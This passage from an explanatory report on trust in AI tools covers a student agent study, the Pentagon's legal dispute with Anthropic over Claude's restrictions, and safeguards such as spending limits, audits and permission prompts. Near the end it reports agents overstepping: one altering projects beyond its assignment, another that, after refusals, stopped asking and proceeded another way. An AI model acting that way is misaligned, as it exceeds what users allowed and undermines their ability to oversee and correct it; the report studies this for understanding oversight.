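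Ability may explain part of the drop in trust, though, because the email also had the lowest success rating. The wish to be asked first is harder to explain this way, because it was about two points higher for the email than for the other tasks, while the success rating was only 0.6 to 1.1 points lower.

The agent had not disobeyed anyone, since its task was to send the email. One student admitted telling it to send the email but had still expected a chance to review the message first. The students seem to have wanted control over an action they couldn't undo, which isn't quite the same as wanting an agent with better values. They were using a test account and made-up documents, so they might have been more cautious with their own email.

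After the session, 14 of the 20 students said the agent was more capable than an ordinary chatbot, and 18 said it was riskier. These answers are consistent, because giving an agent the ability to send emails also creates the risk that it will send the wrong one.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the US Department of War (the Pentagon) had to decide how much control to accept from the maker of an AI model. It wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March, after the company refused to drop them, the Secretary of War designated it a supply-chain risk.

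On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the Department of War's two designations by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute about a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

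Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions for ever. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

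Judge Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic said in its petition that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motives.

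In August, a California court had set aside the department's other designation, which was made under a narrower law. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". The appeals court did not dispute that decision but said it had no bearing on the broader law. As of 20 November, the appeals court had not ruled on the request for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed similar pro-government rulings before.

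Questionnaires on integrity often combine keeping one's word with sharing the customer's values, but the two were separate in this dispute. Anthropic stated its restrictions in advance and kept to them, so a customer who rejected those restrictions could rate it highly for keeping its word and still see its values as a poor match. For the department, openness about the limits did not remove the risk that Claude would refuse a task during an operation.

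The judges decided what a law allows and did not measure how much soldiers or officials trusted Claude, so none of this is evidence about users' psychology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of them suggested at a hearing in May that the government's lack of trust in the vendor could justify the label. Even if it could, that wouldn't show how common the distrust is or what caused it.

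### Safeguards that reduce the need for trust

Users can sometimes avoid judging a maker's motives by limiting what the tool can do. In terms of Mayer and colleagues' model, such a limit lowers the risk that trust has to exceed.

The bookkeeper's firm, for instance, has $40,000 in the bank and is thinking of letting her AI assistant pay suppliers. She puts the chance that the assistant will empty the account within a year, through a mistake, a break-in or dishonesty at its maker, at one in 1,000. The expected loss is $40. If the bank limits the assistant to $500 in total, the expected loss falls to 50 cents. Without the limit, the expected loss would be that low only if the chance of losing the money were one in 80,000, and no record she could observe would establish that.

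Other safeguards protect against different things, and each leaves something to trust.

| Safeguard | What it does | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption on the user's own device | Stops the maker from reading stored passwords | That the program encrypts them properly |
| Open code | Lets outsiders look for hidden functions | That someone competent has looked, and that the installed program matches the code |
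| Independent audit | Checks the maker's claims at a particular time | The auditor, and whatever the maker has changed since |
| Limited permissions | Cap the harm the tool can do | The bank or operating system that enforces the limits |

Updates weaken most of these assurances, because an audit of one version of a program provides little evidence about the next. The appeals court gave a similar answer to Anthropic's point about the kill switch.

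Signs of a safeguard can also lead people to trust a tool more than the safeguard justifies. In a preliminary study, Carreira and colleagues added a green icon for formal verification to some features of a password manager. Three of the ten people who saw it thought the whole program was verified. None of it was actually verified, although the researchers had told participants that some verified features were not fully implemented. Participants also said they trusted the version with the icon more.

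Permission requests protect only the users who pay attention to them. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants had approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped. Letting people write rules in advance blocked less overreach than asking them about each action or having another AI review it. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make those decisions later.

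An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do things the user didn't want. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. Another practitioner refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued a different way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals.

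In the survey, 58% of practitioners wanted a lasting record of what agents had done, and 56% wanted finer control over what agents could access. Narrow permissions can prevent harm that a record would only help users discover afterwards. The bookkeeper can let her assistant read invoices without giving it the firm's email password. She can also test the bank's $500 limit by asking the assistant to pay a supplier $501.
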